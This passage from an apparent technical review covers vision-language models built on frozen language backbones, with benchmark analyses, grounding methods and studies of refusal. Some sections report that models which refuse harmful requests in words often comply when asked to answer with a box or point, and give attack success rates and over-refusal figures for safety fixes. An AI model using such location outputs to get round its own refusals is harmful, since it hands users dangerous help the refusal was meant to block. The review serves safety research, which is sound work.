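On MMMU-Pro, the image gave GLM-5.2 about 250 more correct answers out of 1,730. The blind model got about 1,000 questions wrong, so the image made up a quarter of the shortfall:

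$$\frac{56.8 - 42.3}{100 - 42.3} \approx 0.25$$

This is a net figure, because an image can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In MMMU's accounting questions, where the picture often contains numbers missing from the text, accuracy rose from 36.7 to 56.7 percent. In art, it fell from 63.3 to 56.7 percent, which is probably a difference of only two questions.

BLIP-2, released in 2023, scored 34.0 percent on MMMU, less than half of GLM-5.2's 71.4. But GLM-5.2 scored 63.6 without any image, so most of its lead over BLIP-2 could come from a better language model rather than better vision.

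On MMMU-Pro, the Qwen3 models' scores with images rose with model size, while their blind scores stayed about the same. This suggests that the larger models made better use of the image, even though the encoder and the type of projector stayed the same.

#### Several images at once

GLM-5.2 gained almost nothing from images on BLINK's multi-image tasks. With the images, it gave no readable answer in 44.5 percent of cases, so the scoring software chose one at random. Without them, this happened in 1.7 percent of cases.

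The missing answers do not seem to hide much ability. If the random choices were right 37.1 percent of the time, the average rate for guessing, the model was right on about 42 percent of the questions it did answer. The model probably failed because its training conversations contained only single images. A larger language model did not make up for the lack of multi-image examples.

### Why the largest models do not belong on the same curve

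The researchers trained the four Qwen3 models with the same settings, so comparing them is a fair way to judge the effect of size. For GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra, they used different training software, rewards and judges, and stopped reinforcement learning after 154 and 118 updates respectively, so differences between these two models and the Qwen3 models may not be due to size alone.

The two larger models also ran at their highest reasoning setting and could use 131,072 tokens per reply, while the Qwen3 models were limited to 6,144. Because reasoning matters so much on MMMU-Pro, the longer limit could account for part of the larger models' 12-point lead.

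The total number of weights is also misleading. GLM-5.2 is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only some of its weights, about 40 billion, compared with 32 billion for the largest Qwen3 model. The computation per token is therefore fairly similar, although GLM-5.2 can store far more knowledge.

Another frozen version of GLM-5.2 shows that a large backbone is not enough by itself. It uses the vision encoder from Google's Gemma 4 and a different connector. *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* reports a score of 52.0 percent on MMMU, well below the 63.6 percent that Base Labs measured without any image. Both systems have the same language model, so the gap must come from differences in the test settings, the encoder or the training of the connector.

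A later result in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* casts doubt on the paper's argument that the almost equal MMMU-Pro scores of GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra point to a ceiling in the task. With the same recipe, the newer GLM-5.3 scored 62.9 percent with images and 41.9 percent without, a gain of 21.0 points. GLM-5.2 had scored almost the same without images, so the improvement came from using the image better, though the researchers also changed the generation settings slightly.

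GLM-5.3 kept its gain when the images were moderately damaged, and even removing all colour did not lower the score. Severe noise cut accuracy to 41.3 percent, about the same as with no image.

### The gap to jointly trained models

Kimi K2.6 is the most informative comparison because Base Labs reused its encoder. The Kimi team reports an MMMU-Pro score of 79.4 for it, 22.6 points above the frozen GLM-5.2 and 16.5 above GLM-5.3. Both groups used the official method, a temperature of 1.0 and a long reasoning limit. Base Labs used the standard set of 1,730 questions, but the Kimi team does not name its subset, so the exact gap is uncertain. The gap is probably too large to be explained by a difference in questions.

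The encoder alone cannot explain the frozen systems' lower scores, since Kimi scores much higher with the same encoder. But freezing cannot explain the whole gap either, because Kimi also has a different language model. Without a blind score for Kimi, we don't know how much of its 79.4 comes from the image.

The amount of training differs enormously as well. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on K2.6's predecessor, describes a very short stage in which only the projector learned. After that, the developers trained the encoder and the language model together on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. The first stage of the Base Labs recipe covered at most

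$$2 \times 131{,}072 \times 5{,}120 \approx 1.3 \text{ billion}$$

tokens, where 5,120 is the maximum length of a conversation. The frozen systems may also owe part of their ability to joint training, because K2.6's encoder presumably learned alongside a language model in the same way.

Comparisons on other tests are less exact. K2.5 scored 84.3 percent on MMMU, compared with 71.4 percent for GLM-5.2, but 10.1 percent of GLM-5.2's replies contained no readable answer. On BLINK, K2.5 scored 78.9 percent, while GLM-5.2's two results combine to about 44 percent. Much of that gap comes from GLM-5.2's trouble with multiple images.

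An experiment in *Kimi K2.5* suggests that a language model benefits from learning with images early. The developers varied when images were introduced while keeping the total amounts of text and image data fixed. The model scored 43.8 on visual reasoning and 65.7 on reading text in images when images made up a tenth of the data from the start, compared with 39.0 and 61.5 when images were introduced only after 80 percent of training. The experiment did not include a frozen text model, which is a more extreme case because it never learns from images.

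### Does freezing cost less in a larger model?

The Base Labs study has no versions with a trained language model, so it cannot show whether the gap between frozen and trained versions shrinks with size. The NVLM-X experiments can, at least between 34 and 72 billion parameters. The table uses scores from Dai and colleagues to show how much the frozen and trained versions each gained from the larger language model. The gap widens if the trained version gained more than the frozen one.

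| Test | Gain, frozen | Gain, trained | Change in the cost of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 8.8 | 5.4 | −3.4 |
| TextVQA | 3.8 | 2.0 | −1.8 |
| VQAv2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| RealWorldQA | 1.9 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| OCRBench (out of 1,000) | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| DocVQA | 3.2 | 3.7 | +0.5 |
| MMMU, validation set | 2.8 | 3.4 | +0.6 |
| AI2D | 3.8 | 4.6 | +0.8 |
| ChartQA | 1.8 | 3.5 | +1.7 |

The gap narrowed on four tests, widened on four and stayed the same on one. Excluding OCRBench, which has a different scale, the average gap barely changed, from 4.5 to 4.1 points. On MMMU, the gap widened by 0.6 points on the validation set but narrowed by 1.0 on the test set.

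A larger frozen model did not make up for freezing on tasks that involve reading. The frozen 72-billion-parameter version scored lower than the trained 34-billion-parameter version on all five tests of text, charts and diagrams, including 722 against 802 on OCRBench. The frozen version scored slightly higher on the other four tests.

These results do not isolate the effect of size either. The smaller system used a Yi model and the larger one used Qwen2, which was far stronger on text. Dai and colleagues also did not optimise the smaller system carefully.

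Meta's frozen Llama 3 vision models allow a comparison within one family. The MMMU score rose from 60.6 with the 70-billion-parameter model to 64.5 with the 405-billion-parameter model, while the DocVQA score rose only from 92.2 to 92.6. This again suggests that size helps reasoning more than reading, although DocVQA had little room left to improve and the larger model also had a larger adapter.

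### No refusal tests at the largest sizes

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* does not test refusal or any other safety behaviour. All of its benchmarks are multiple-choice, and it describes no safety examples in the training data. The largest frozen systems are therefore untested on safety when a request includes an image. On text-only requests, their refusals should match those of the original models, for the reasons given earlier.

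The older frozen systems are a poor guide to the likely results of such tests. InstructBLIP probably looked safe on requests written in images partly because it read images badly. GLM-5.2's projector was trained on mathematics problems that appeared only as pictures, so the model is likely to understand a harmful request written in an image. Its score on such requests would therefore be better evidence of whether refusal carries over from text to images.

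In an early write-up, Baseten reports that GLM-5.2 could identify people whom the training data never mentioned, and presents this as a sign of how well the adapter generalises. Llama 3.2 Vision, by contrast, often refuses requests that it classifies as attempts to identify someone. Text-only training doesn't teach a model to be cautious with photographs of strangers, and freezing the model preserves that gap too.

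## What happens to locating objects and following instructions?

A frozen language model starts with almost no training in describing where objects are in an image. Better training data for the connector, extra weights for images, or a separate locating module can provide much of this ability. Freezing also makes a model worse at following instructions about images, by about 5 to 12 points in the main comparison, but it protects the model's ability to follow text-only instructions.

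### How a language model writes a box

Grounding ties words to places in an image, usually by giving a box around an object. *CogVLM* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes a common method in which the language model writes the box as text. The user asks where the dog is, and the model answers with four numbers for the left, top, right and bottom edges. Each number is scaled to run from 000 to 999, whatever the size of the image. If a photograph is 1,000 pixels wide and 500 high, and the dog spans pixels 250 to 500 across and 100 to 400 down, the answer is roughly 250, 200, 500, 800.

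Tests of this ability usually compare the model's box $A$ with a human-drawn box $B$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of } A \cap B}{\text{area of } A \cup B}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union, and an answer normally counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. This is fairly lenient, since a box of the right size still passes when it is a third of its width too far to one side.

A text-only model is trained on many numbers, including coordinates in code and web pages, but it never has to link them to a picture. If the image tokens come from a 24 by 24 grid, the 200th token describes the patch in row 9, column 8. Text training doesn't teach the model to work this out from the token's place in the sequence. The image vectors can also carry position. CogVLM relies on this because it gives all the image tokens the same position number in the language model. The frozen layers then have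 to turn whatever the vectors contain into the right digits.

The training objective doesn't make this easy, because it rewards the probability of the exact correct tokens and gives no extra credit for guessing 499 rather than 900 when the answer is 500.

### What 1,000 examples did for GLM-5.2

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* reports that the frozen GLM-5.2 gained only 4.1 points from seeing the image on BLINK's object localisation task. It gained 24.4 points on spatial relations and 20.2 on relative depth, so its projector conveyed a good deal about layout. Object localisation needs more precision, because each question shows two boxes and asks which one fits the object better. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 122 questions, in which case the gain would be five more correct answers.

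The researchers then trained the projector further on 1,000 examples of a single task, going through them ten times, while the encoder and the language model stayed frozen. They did this for each of nine tasks, with both Qwen3 32B and GLM-5.2. The table shows accuracy in percent on six of the tasks.

| BLINK task | GLM-5.2 before | GLM-5.2 after | Qwen3 32B before | Qwen3 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
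| Finding the same point in two photographs | 26.2 | 56.4 | 26.2 | 53.5 |
| Matching equivalent parts of two objects | 23.7 | 40.3 | 26.6 | 28.1 |
| Object localisation | 47.5 | 63.1 | 45.9 | 59.0 |
| Judging which surface is darker | 27.6 | 35.8 | 29.9 | 41.8 |
| Fitting a missing piece into a picture | 50.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 57.3 |
| Counting | 40.0 | 45.8 | 40.8 | 37.5 |

After extra training, GLM-5.2's accuracy on object localisation rose from slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing to 63.1 percent, a gain of about 19 correct answers. Its language weights did not change, so part of the original limit must have come from the projector and its training data, not the frozen model. The combined score on the other 13 BLINK tasks also rose, from 39.3 to 43.4 percent.

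The improvement was much larger on held-out questions built the same way as the training examples, from 56.4 to 89.2 percent, so much of what the projector learned seems to have been specific to that kind of question. Each result comes from a single training run. The 47.5 and 63.1 percent figures can't be compared with the earlier gain of 4.1 points, because in the earlier test the model reasoned and wrote out its answer, while here the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the answer options.

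All the tests in the study are multiple-choice, so they do not show whether GLM-5.2 could produce usable coordinates for a bounding box, which is much harder than choosing between two boxes.

### CogVLM's image-only weights

CogVLM writes its own bounding boxes. On RefCOCO, a set of phrases that each describe one object in a photograph, about 93 percent of its boxes were correct. Qwen-VL, whose developers trained the language model itself, reached 89 percent, and the specialised detector Grounding DINO reached 91 percent.

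CogVLM differs from the frozen GLM-5.2 in its visual expert, a separate set of weights for image tokens, and in its training on locating objects. Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 40 million images, using software to pick out the nouns in each caption and a detection model to draw a box for each noun. They trained CogVLM on a mix of this data and ordinary captions for 60,000 steps, then tuned a separate version, CogVLM-Grounding, on several public datasets. These included training data from RefCOCO, so the model had already seen examples similar to those in the test.

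If a model with frozen text weights locates objects in a picture well, that would mean the original text layers can write their coordinates once the image positions hold the information in a suitable form.

The text weights may not have stayed frozen to the end. Wang and colleagues state that all the original language weights are fixed, but when they explain how they tuned CogVLM-Grounding, they describe the data and don't list which weights changed. The first chat recipe updated the language model. For the next generation, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *CogVLM2* that they fine-tuned every parameter in the final image stage.

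Wang and colleagues compared training only the adapter, training the language model and training the visual expert, but they tested captioning and question answering, not box prediction. CogVLM's high score therefore shows how well a model with image-only weights can locate objects, but not how much freezing the language model reduces that ability.

### Reading locations from attention

A builder can also locate objects without having the language model output coordinates. When a model writes the word "balloon", its attention heads assign weights to the image tokens, and these weights are often higher where the balloon is. *Emergent Visual Grounding in Large Multimodal Models Without Grounding Supervision* (2024) turned maps of these weights into object outlines using SAM, a ready-made segmentation model.

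*F-LMM* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained a small module to do this more accurately. For each word that names an object, it collects the attention map from every head in every layer. A small image-processing network converts these maps into a rough mask of the object's pixels, and a second network, adapted from SAM, refines the mask. A single linear layer selects which words in the reply need a mask. Training took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors and changed none of the vision-language model's weights, so its written replies stayed the same.

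The table compares F-LMM with three models fine-tuned to produce masks. The RefCOCO scores here measure the overlap between the predicted and true masks. MMBench has multiple-choice questions about images, and MM-Vet has open-ended ones. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | RefCOCO masks | MMBench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA 7B, fine-tuned | 74.9 | 0.4 | 19.1 |
| LaSagnA 7B, fine-tuned | 76.8 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
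| GLaMM 7B, fine-tuned | 78.6 | 36.8 | 10.3 |
| F-LMM with frozen LLaVA-1.5 7B | 75.2 | 64.3 | 30.5 |

A model that picked letters at random would score far above 0.4 on MMBench. LISA and LaSagnA must have been failing to answer in the required form, since both could still answer some of the open questions. GLaMM made the same kind of mistake in an example from the paper, treating a yes-or-no question as a request to mark an object. Wu and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting on grounding data that contain only simple, repetitive requests. The models did not all start from the same vision-language model, but that could hardly explain scores of zero.

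With LLaVA-1.5, F-LMM's masks score 3.4 points lower than GLaMM's on RefCOCO and 7.7 lower on RefCOCOg, which has longer descriptions. F-LMM does better at marking every object that a long caption mentions, scoring 64.8 to GLaMM's 55.8. A good part of that result comes from SAM. In a smaller version of F-LMM, passing the rough mask to the refining network raised the score on this task from 50.8 to 63.4. The refining network also receives image features from SAM's encoder, so not all of the location information comes from the frozen model.

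The frozen model can use the located region to answer questions. When Wu and colleagues had F-LMM find the relevant region of a page and then answer from an enlarged view of it, DeepSeek-VL 7B's score on document questions rose from 43.2 to 53.8.

More recent work suggests that the trained module may not always be necessary. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) selects a few heads that are good at locating objects and uses them without any fine-tuning. Its results are close to F-LMM's with 7-billion-parameter models but worse with smaller ones. *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) instead trains a detector, Grounding DINO, to draw the boxes using context from a frozen vision-language model. The detector can return no box if nothing in the picture matches the request.

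"Frozen" means something different here than in most of the studies described so far. LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL were finished vision-language models when Wu and colleagues froze them, and LLaVA-1.5's language model had already been fine-tuned on images. F-LMM preserves the abilities such a model already has, including chatting about pictures, but it cannot restore refusal that earlier training removed. The method has not been tested on a text-only chat model behind a projector. The results for GLM-5.2 give some reason to expect that it would work, since a simple classifier could separate object patches from background using the projector's output alone.

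### Following instructions about images

Garg and Bas ran the most direct test of how freezing affects instructions about images in *On the Performance of Multimodal Language Models* (2023). They trained several versions of LLaVA on 80,000 of its instruction examples, freezing Vicuna 7B in some and training it in others. They also varied the connector and the vision encoder.

| Connector | Vision encoder | Vicuna frozen | Vicuna trained | Gap |
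|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple projection | 0.3 billion parameters | 66.7 | 78.5 | 11.8 |
| Query transformer | 0.3 billion parameters | 74.1 | 80.2 | 6.1 |
| Query transformer | 1 billion parameters | 79.3 | 83.9 | 4.6 |

Training Vicuna helped every time, but it helped less as the visual parts improved. With the best connector and encoder, the frozen version slightly outscored the trained version that had the simple projection. A builder who keeps the backbone frozen can therefore recover much of the loss by improving the connector and encoder.

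These scores are not percentages of correct answers. The test has 90 questions about 30 photographs. GPT-4 wrote a reference answer to each one from the photograph's captions and object positions, without seeing the photograph. It then gave both the reference and the model's answer a mark from 1 to 10, again without seeing the photograph. The score is the ratio between them:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mark for the model's answer}}{\text{mark for GPT-4's answer}}$$

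An answer that gets 7 when the reference gets 9 therefore scores about 78. Garg and Bas averaged scores over five replies and both orders of presentation, because GPT-4's marks can depend on which answer comes first.

#### How much of the gap is style?

GPT-4 wrote the answers in LLaVA's training data, and it also wrote the reference answers and scored the models' answers in the evaluation. A model that learns GPT-4's way of answering could therefore score higher without recognizing more in the image. Training Vicuna's weights teaches that style directly, whereas a frozen Vicuna can be steered toward it only through the image tokens. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a connector can convey the desired style and length of captions only superficially.

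Other results fit this explanation. When Garg and Bas compared five publicly available systems, the three that had trained on LLaVA's data took the top three places on LLaVA's questions. InstructBLIP came first with a score of 83.3, although its Vicuna was frozen, while LLaVA, with a trained Vicuna, scored 78.0. InstructBLIP also had a larger encoder and about a hundred times as many instruction examples, so its lead is not evidence against training the backbone. But its score does show that a frozen model can do well on this test if its connector has learned from similar answers.

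Training Vicuna also made little difference on two tests with fixed answers. With the simple projection, accuracy rose from 50.7 to 51.9 percent on true-or-false statements about where things are, and stayed at about 35 percent on illustrated science questions. The true-or-false result is weak evidence, because guessing gets about 50 percent. Neither version had learned the task, so we can't tell from these scores which one sees better.

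Style probably does not explain the whole gap. With the simple projection, training raised the score by 16.7 points on conversational questions but only by 6.3 on detailed descriptions, where GPT-4's long, fluent style should matter at least as much. There are only 30 questions of each type, so the difference may be partly chance. A researcher could test the effect of style by having another model rewrite the frozen version's answers in GPT-4's style, without adding facts, and scoring them again.

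Training the backbone can also cause problems of style. Hong and colleagues found that adding questions with very short answers to the training data made their models worse at conversation, so they put the label "Short Answer" before those answers to help the model distinguish them from conversational data.

### Instructions in text are a separate matter

With a frozen backbone and no image, a request to summarise an email in three words gets the same reply as it would from the original chat model. A request to describe a photograph in three words passes through the same weights, but the image tokens may carry a learned bias towards captions of ordinary length, as they did towards clumsy writing in the first version of MiniGPT-4. Garg and Bas tested only instructions that came with a photograph, including the reasoning questions they regard as mostly a test of the language model.

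Training the backbone can damage its language ability. When Wang and colleagues trained CogVLM's language model directly on captioned web images, its MMLU score fell to 24.9 percent within 2,500 steps, which is no better than guessing. Training on captions alone is an extreme case, and mixing in text prevents much of the damage. Hong and colleagues mixed in text when training GLM-4V, a related model without a visual expert, but still saw a slight decline on language tasks. They describe language and visual abilities as competing with each other.

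### Refusal when the answer is a location

A model that learns to give locations can also answer a harmful request by marking a place in an image. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, an October 2026 study by researchers at Apple and the University of California, Riverside, tested whether models refuse to answer this way too. The researchers wrote 15,401 harmful requests in two forms, one asking for an answer in words and the other for a point or box on the same image. In one example, the user asks which part of a room someone could use to inject drugs without staff noticing. Qwen3-VL-8B declined to answer in words but returned a box when asked for a location.

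The table gives the percentage of requests refused by Qwen3-VL-8B and the average for all five models in the study.

| Type of request | Qwen3-VL-8B, in words | Qwen3-VL-8B, location | Average, in words | Average, location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm (659 pairs) | 78.0 | 9.7 | 62.9 | 19.4 |
| Social stereotypes (14,578 pairs) | 88.8 | 15.0 | 75.9 | 16.7 |
| Physical danger around robots (164 pairs) | 45.7 | 4.9 | 43.8 | 12.7 |

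Every model refused less often when it had to give a location, in all three groups. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused 93.6 percent of the direct-harm requests when it had to answer in words, refused only 74.1 percent when it had to give a location. The true gaps may be wider, because the scoring counted a box around a clearly irrelevant object as a refusal, even if the model had tried to comply and missed.

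Perhaps the models had no obvious way to refuse when answering in coordinates. To test this, the researchers told them in the system prompt that they could decline by returning a tiny placeholder box in the corner. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate for location requests involving direct harm rose to 39.5 percent, still about half its rate when answering in words. Its refusal rate for location requests involving stereotypes fell to 11.8 percent.

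The researchers attribute this to a gap between safety training, which teaches models to refuse in words, and grounding training, which teaches them to produce coordinates. Learning the first kind of response does not, on their account, carry over to the second. In a later experiment, training with safety examples only in question form left the refusal rate for directly harmful location requests at 1.8 percent. Failure to notice the harm cannot fully explain the low refusal rates. VisionReasoner-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, reasoned in favour of refusing 64.5 percent of the stereotype requests, but still marked someone or something in more than 99 percent of cases.

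None of this measures the effect of freezing, because Qwen3-VL's developers trained its language model on images. A frozen chat model with a connector trained to make it output bounding boxes might refuse more or less often. It would keep its original refusal weights, but it learned to refuse from text, before it had any reason to give a location.

Even if the frozen model refuses perfectly in text, a system that leaves the locating to a separate module could still give the user the location, unless the builder makes the software check for a refusal first. F-LMM's mask comes from attention maps, and the boxes in *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* come from a detector, so neither output has to pass through the text of the reply.

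## Can refusal be kept or restored without giving up visual ability?

Safety training can restore most refusal of harmful image requests with little loss in visual scores, but the model often refuses more harmless requests too. If the backbone stays frozen, small additions around it can provide part of this benefit.

Researchers have tried adding safety components while keeping the model's weights fixed, freezing only some layers, and training the whole language model and then restoring refusal. In *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained extra input vectors for existing models. In *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models*, Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024) attached safety modules to LLaVA-1.5. Lee and colleagues froze some layers of Llama 2 Chat and also tried two kinds of safety tuning. Zong and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5 on safety examples.

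The table gives each result before and after the change. The first two columns of figures are attack success rates. All figures are percentages except the visual scores, which are out of 100.

| Method and model | Harmful text | Harmful image requests | Harmless requests refused | Visual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned input vectors, Llama 3.2 Vision | not tested | 75.2 → 18.1 | 0.25 → 0.50 | 51.3 → 50.7 |
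| Safety modules, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 26.5 → 7.5 | scored differently | 8.8 → 23.1 | 64.3 → 66.8 |
| Layers 6–14 frozen, Llama 2 Chat | 58.6 → 41.3 | 97.3 → 91.5 | 25.1 → 27.4 | 64.3 → 65.2 |
| Safety data mixed into image training, Llama 2 Chat | 54.4 → 44.8 | 96.2 → 3.1 | 19.6 → 21.2 | 64.3 → 64.1 |
| Safety data alone afterwards, Llama 2 Chat | 54.4 → 0.7 | 96.2 → 0.7 | 19.6 → 73.2 | 64.3 → 42.3 |
| Safety and ordinary data afterwards, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 26.5 → 6.0 | 87.5 → 0.9 | 8.8 → 19.2 | 61.4 → 62.8 |

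The studies used different tests, so changes within a row are more informative than differences between rows. The original chat models are a useful reference for text requests, because a fully frozen backbone would keep their scores. On the same tests, Llama 2 Chat answered 10.4 percent of the harmful text requests and refused 68.0 percent of the harmless ones. For Vicuna 7B, the backbone of LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 9.5 and 26.0 percent, respectively.

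### Learned inputs for a frozen model

Li and colleagues leave every weight of a finished vision-language model unchanged and learn one addition to its input, which is the same for every request. In the version that worked best overall, they place a list of learned vectors $\delta$ between the image tokens and the words of the question:

$$[Z;\ \delta;\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]$$

The method builds on prompt tuning, which trains extra vectors only at the model's input. Llama 3.2 Vision gets 300 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, about 1.2 million in total, compared with the language model's 8 billion weights. Its input sequence contains no image tokens, so the vectors presumably come before the words. The other version adds a fixed pattern of small values to the pixels of every image.

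The training set has only 1,000 requests. In 400 of them, a harmful image comes with a question that is harmless by itself, and the target answer is a refusal drawn from a varied list. Another 400 use nearly the same wording with a harmless image. For example, a harmful request might ask how to make someone look like the injured person in a picture, while its harmless counterpart asks how to train someone to fly the aeroplane in another. The last 200 are ordinary requests. For all 600 harmless requests, the target is the model's answer from before the researchers added anything.

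The training software runs the model with $\delta$ in place and minimises

$$L(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\log p_\delta(y_{\text{refuse}})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\delta \,\|\, p_0)\big].$$

The first term makes refusals of harmful images more probable. The second penalises any difference between the model's output probabilities with the vectors, $p_\delta$, and without them, $p_0$. Training changes only $\delta$.

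The harmless requests with matching wording were essential. When Li and colleagues left them out of training, Llama 3.2 Vision refused 91 percent of such requests, so the vectors had mostly learned to react to the wording. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose to 15 percent, and the model refused only about half of the harmful images in categories it had not trained on. With the matching requests included, it refused 70 to 93 percent of the harmful images in each of those categories.

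#### Which of the test models were frozen?

Only one of the three test models has a language backbone that stayed frozen during image training. The backbones of Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-1.5 were trained. The table shows refusal rates (in percent) and scores on MM-Vet's open-ended questions for the learned vectors.

| Model | Backbone during image training | Harmful image requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MM-Vet |
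|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | Frozen | 24.8 → 81.9 | 0.25 → 0.50 | 51.3 → 50.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Trained | 19.0 → 65.6 | 0.50 → 1.75 | 45.7 → 44.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Trained | 7.7 → 52.0 | 0 → 1.50 | 30.9 → 29.7 |

The frozen model, Llama 3.2 Vision, did best, but that doesn't show that freezing helped. Li and colleagues attribute the ranking to how strongly each language model refused to begin with, and Llama's adapter also received safety training.

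They found some evidence that the vectors draw on refusal the model already had. In Llama 3.2 Vision, layers 9 to 20 separate harmful text from harmless text but hardly separate harmful images from harmless ones. With the vectors added, the model's internal state changed much more for harmful images than for harmless ones, and the difference grew in those layers. This location matters because any vectors that worked would have to separate the two kinds of image somewhere, and these did it where the model already handled harmful text.

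The frozen model refused only two of the 400 requests in the over-refusal test, but the test was easy. The requests were everyday ones from the same collection as some of the training data. A harder test would use harmless pictures that look alarming, such as a photo of a kitchen knife or a film still with fake blood.

Simpler additions to the input did worse than the learned pixel pattern. AdaShield, which adds a written safety instruction, raised Llama 3.2 Vision's refusal of harmful image requests to 75.6 percent, but the model also refused 37 percent of harmless ones. With ECSO, which turns the image into a text description for the language model to judge, refusal reached 68.9 percent for harmful requests and 9 percent for harmless ones. Both methods lowered the MM-Vet score by at least 5 points. With the learned pixel pattern, the model refused 84.2 percent of harmful requests and 7.75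 percent of harmless ones, and its MM-Vet score fell by about 4 points.

Li and colleagues do not report testing text-only refusal for these methods. With a frozen backbone, the software can leave the vectors out when there is no image, and the model then refuses text requests exactly as it did before.

### Text-guided training is not a frozen method

Xu and colleagues propose text-guided alignment (TGA) to fix the mismatch they found between image states and caption states. They freeze the language model, Mistral 7B, only while training the projector, then train every weight during instruction tuning.

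For each training image, another model writes a caption, and a search system finds a related text in a large collection. At every layer $j$, the software averages the states of the image tokens ($I_j$), the caption ($C_j$) and the retrieved text ($R_j$). It then adds this term to the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{guide}} = \sum_j \Big[-\cos(I_j, C_j) + \log\big(1 + e^{-(\cos(I_j, C_j) - \cos(R_j, C_j))}\big)\Big]$$

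The first part pulls the image towards its caption. The second part favours an image state closer to the caption than the retrieved text is, so that the model does not simply copy that text.

The resulting model avoided a harmful reply for 30.8 percent of gun images, compared with 1.95 percent for LLaVA-1.6, which also uses Mistral 7B. Mistral's rate was 52.5 percent when it received captions of the images, so more than half of that ability carried over. Visual scores did not fall. The model scored 34.6 on MM-Vet, compared with 32.9 for a version of LLaVA-1.5 built on Mistral.

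Part of the gain may come from the retrieved text that the model receives along with the image. The collection includes 5,000 harmful texts, so the model can receive a written description of danger with a picture of a weapon. Xu and colleagues' model still beat LLaVA-1.5 without retrieved text, so the training itself helped. They did not measure over-refusal.

A builder who freezes the backbone could apply a similar penalty to the projector alone. Yang and colleagues' work on MiniGPT-4, described earlier, is the closest test of this idea.

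### Added modules that look for danger

Liu and colleagues added three trained parts to LLaVA-1.5. A second projector extracts signs of risk from the image features, and a few learned tokens accompany the image tokens. A safety head then combines the image with the user's text and predicts the type and level of risk. If it finds a risk, the software adds a safety instruction to the input. A developer can set different rules for adults and children without retraining the model.

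The researchers trained these parts on about 14,000 examples with the rest of the model frozen, then tested the system before and after also training the language model with LoRA. The LoRA training added little on RTVLM, a set of risky image requests for which GPT-4 scores the responses out of 10. The average score rose from 6.39 to 8.18 with the language model frozen and to 8.26 with LoRA. On pornographic images, the frozen version scored 7.49, compared with 6.82 for the LoRA version and 1.19 for the original LLaVA-1.5. The researchers trained on 80 percent of RTVLM and tested on the rest, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of request.

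Most of the improvement comes from the safety head. Among the LoRA versions, the score on pornographic images was 1.51 with neither the head nor the learned tokens, 1.61 with only the tokens and 7.64 with only the head. The system therefore works largely as an image classifier that writes a warning into the prompt, and relies less on the language model to detect harmful images.

Image training had already weakened refusal in LLaVA-1.5's language model, and freezing the model at that point preserved the loss. The modules made up for it on text requests. With them, the model answered 7.5 percent of unsafe XSTest questions, down from 26.5 percent and slightly below Vicuna's 9.5 percent. It also refused more safe questions, up from 8.8 to 23.1 percent, close to Vicuna's 26.0. The system scored 69.4 points on the separation score used earlier, compared with about 64.5 for both Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5.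 It still answered 67.6 percent of disguised requests, which is a serious weakness.

These text results also show that the modules affect requests without images. Attaching them to a chat model that had stayed frozen from the start would change its text behaviour unless the software switched them off. In this case the modules strengthened refusal but also brought back needless refusals.

### Freezing only some layers

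One compromise is to freeze the layers that matter most for refusal and train the others on images. Lee and colleagues froze layers 6 to 14 of Llama 2 Chat's 32 layers, the ones linked to refusal, during visual instruction tuning. For comparison, they tried freezing the layers before or after those instead. The visual score is the average of three multiple-choice tests, and the other figures are percentages.

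| Frozen layers | Visual score | Harmful text requests answered | Harmful image requests answered | Harmless text requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 58.6 | 97.3 | 25.1 |
| 0–5 | 65.1 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 21.3 |
| 6–14 | 65.2 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 27.4 |
| 15–31 | 48.3 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 26.1 |

Freezing the middle layers cut the attack success rate on text by 17.3 points without lowering the visual score. It helped much less with images, where the model still answered more than 90% of harmful requests. Freezing layers 15 to 31 lowered the visual score by 16 points and did not improve safety.

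The baseline is slightly doubtful. Elsewhere, Lee and colleagues give the same fully trained model attack success rates of 54.4 percent on text and 96.2 percent on images. The safety figures in the table's top row nearly match those they report for a Vicuna model, so they may have copied the wrong row. If 54.4 percent is right, freezing the middle layers cut the rate on text by 13.1 points.

Repeating the experiment with Vicuna 7B produced a similar pattern. The attack success rate fell from 58.7 to 47.6 percent on text and from 97.3 to 93.7 percent on images, while the visual score fell from 61.1 to 60.0.

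Even the best of these options is far from the 10.4 percent that the original Llama 2 Chat scored on text. One likely reason is that a frozen layer works as it did before only if its input is similar to what it received before. Training changes layers 0 to 5, so layer 6 receives different vectors even when the user's words are the same. The layers after 14 change too, and they may no longer turn a signal for refusal into a refusal. Freezing the whole backbone avoids both problems for text.

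The three visual tests also don't focus on documents or charts, where freezing tends to reduce performance most. A builder who needs a model for those tasks would have to check whether freezing the middle layers makes it worse at them.

### Training everything and repairing the damage

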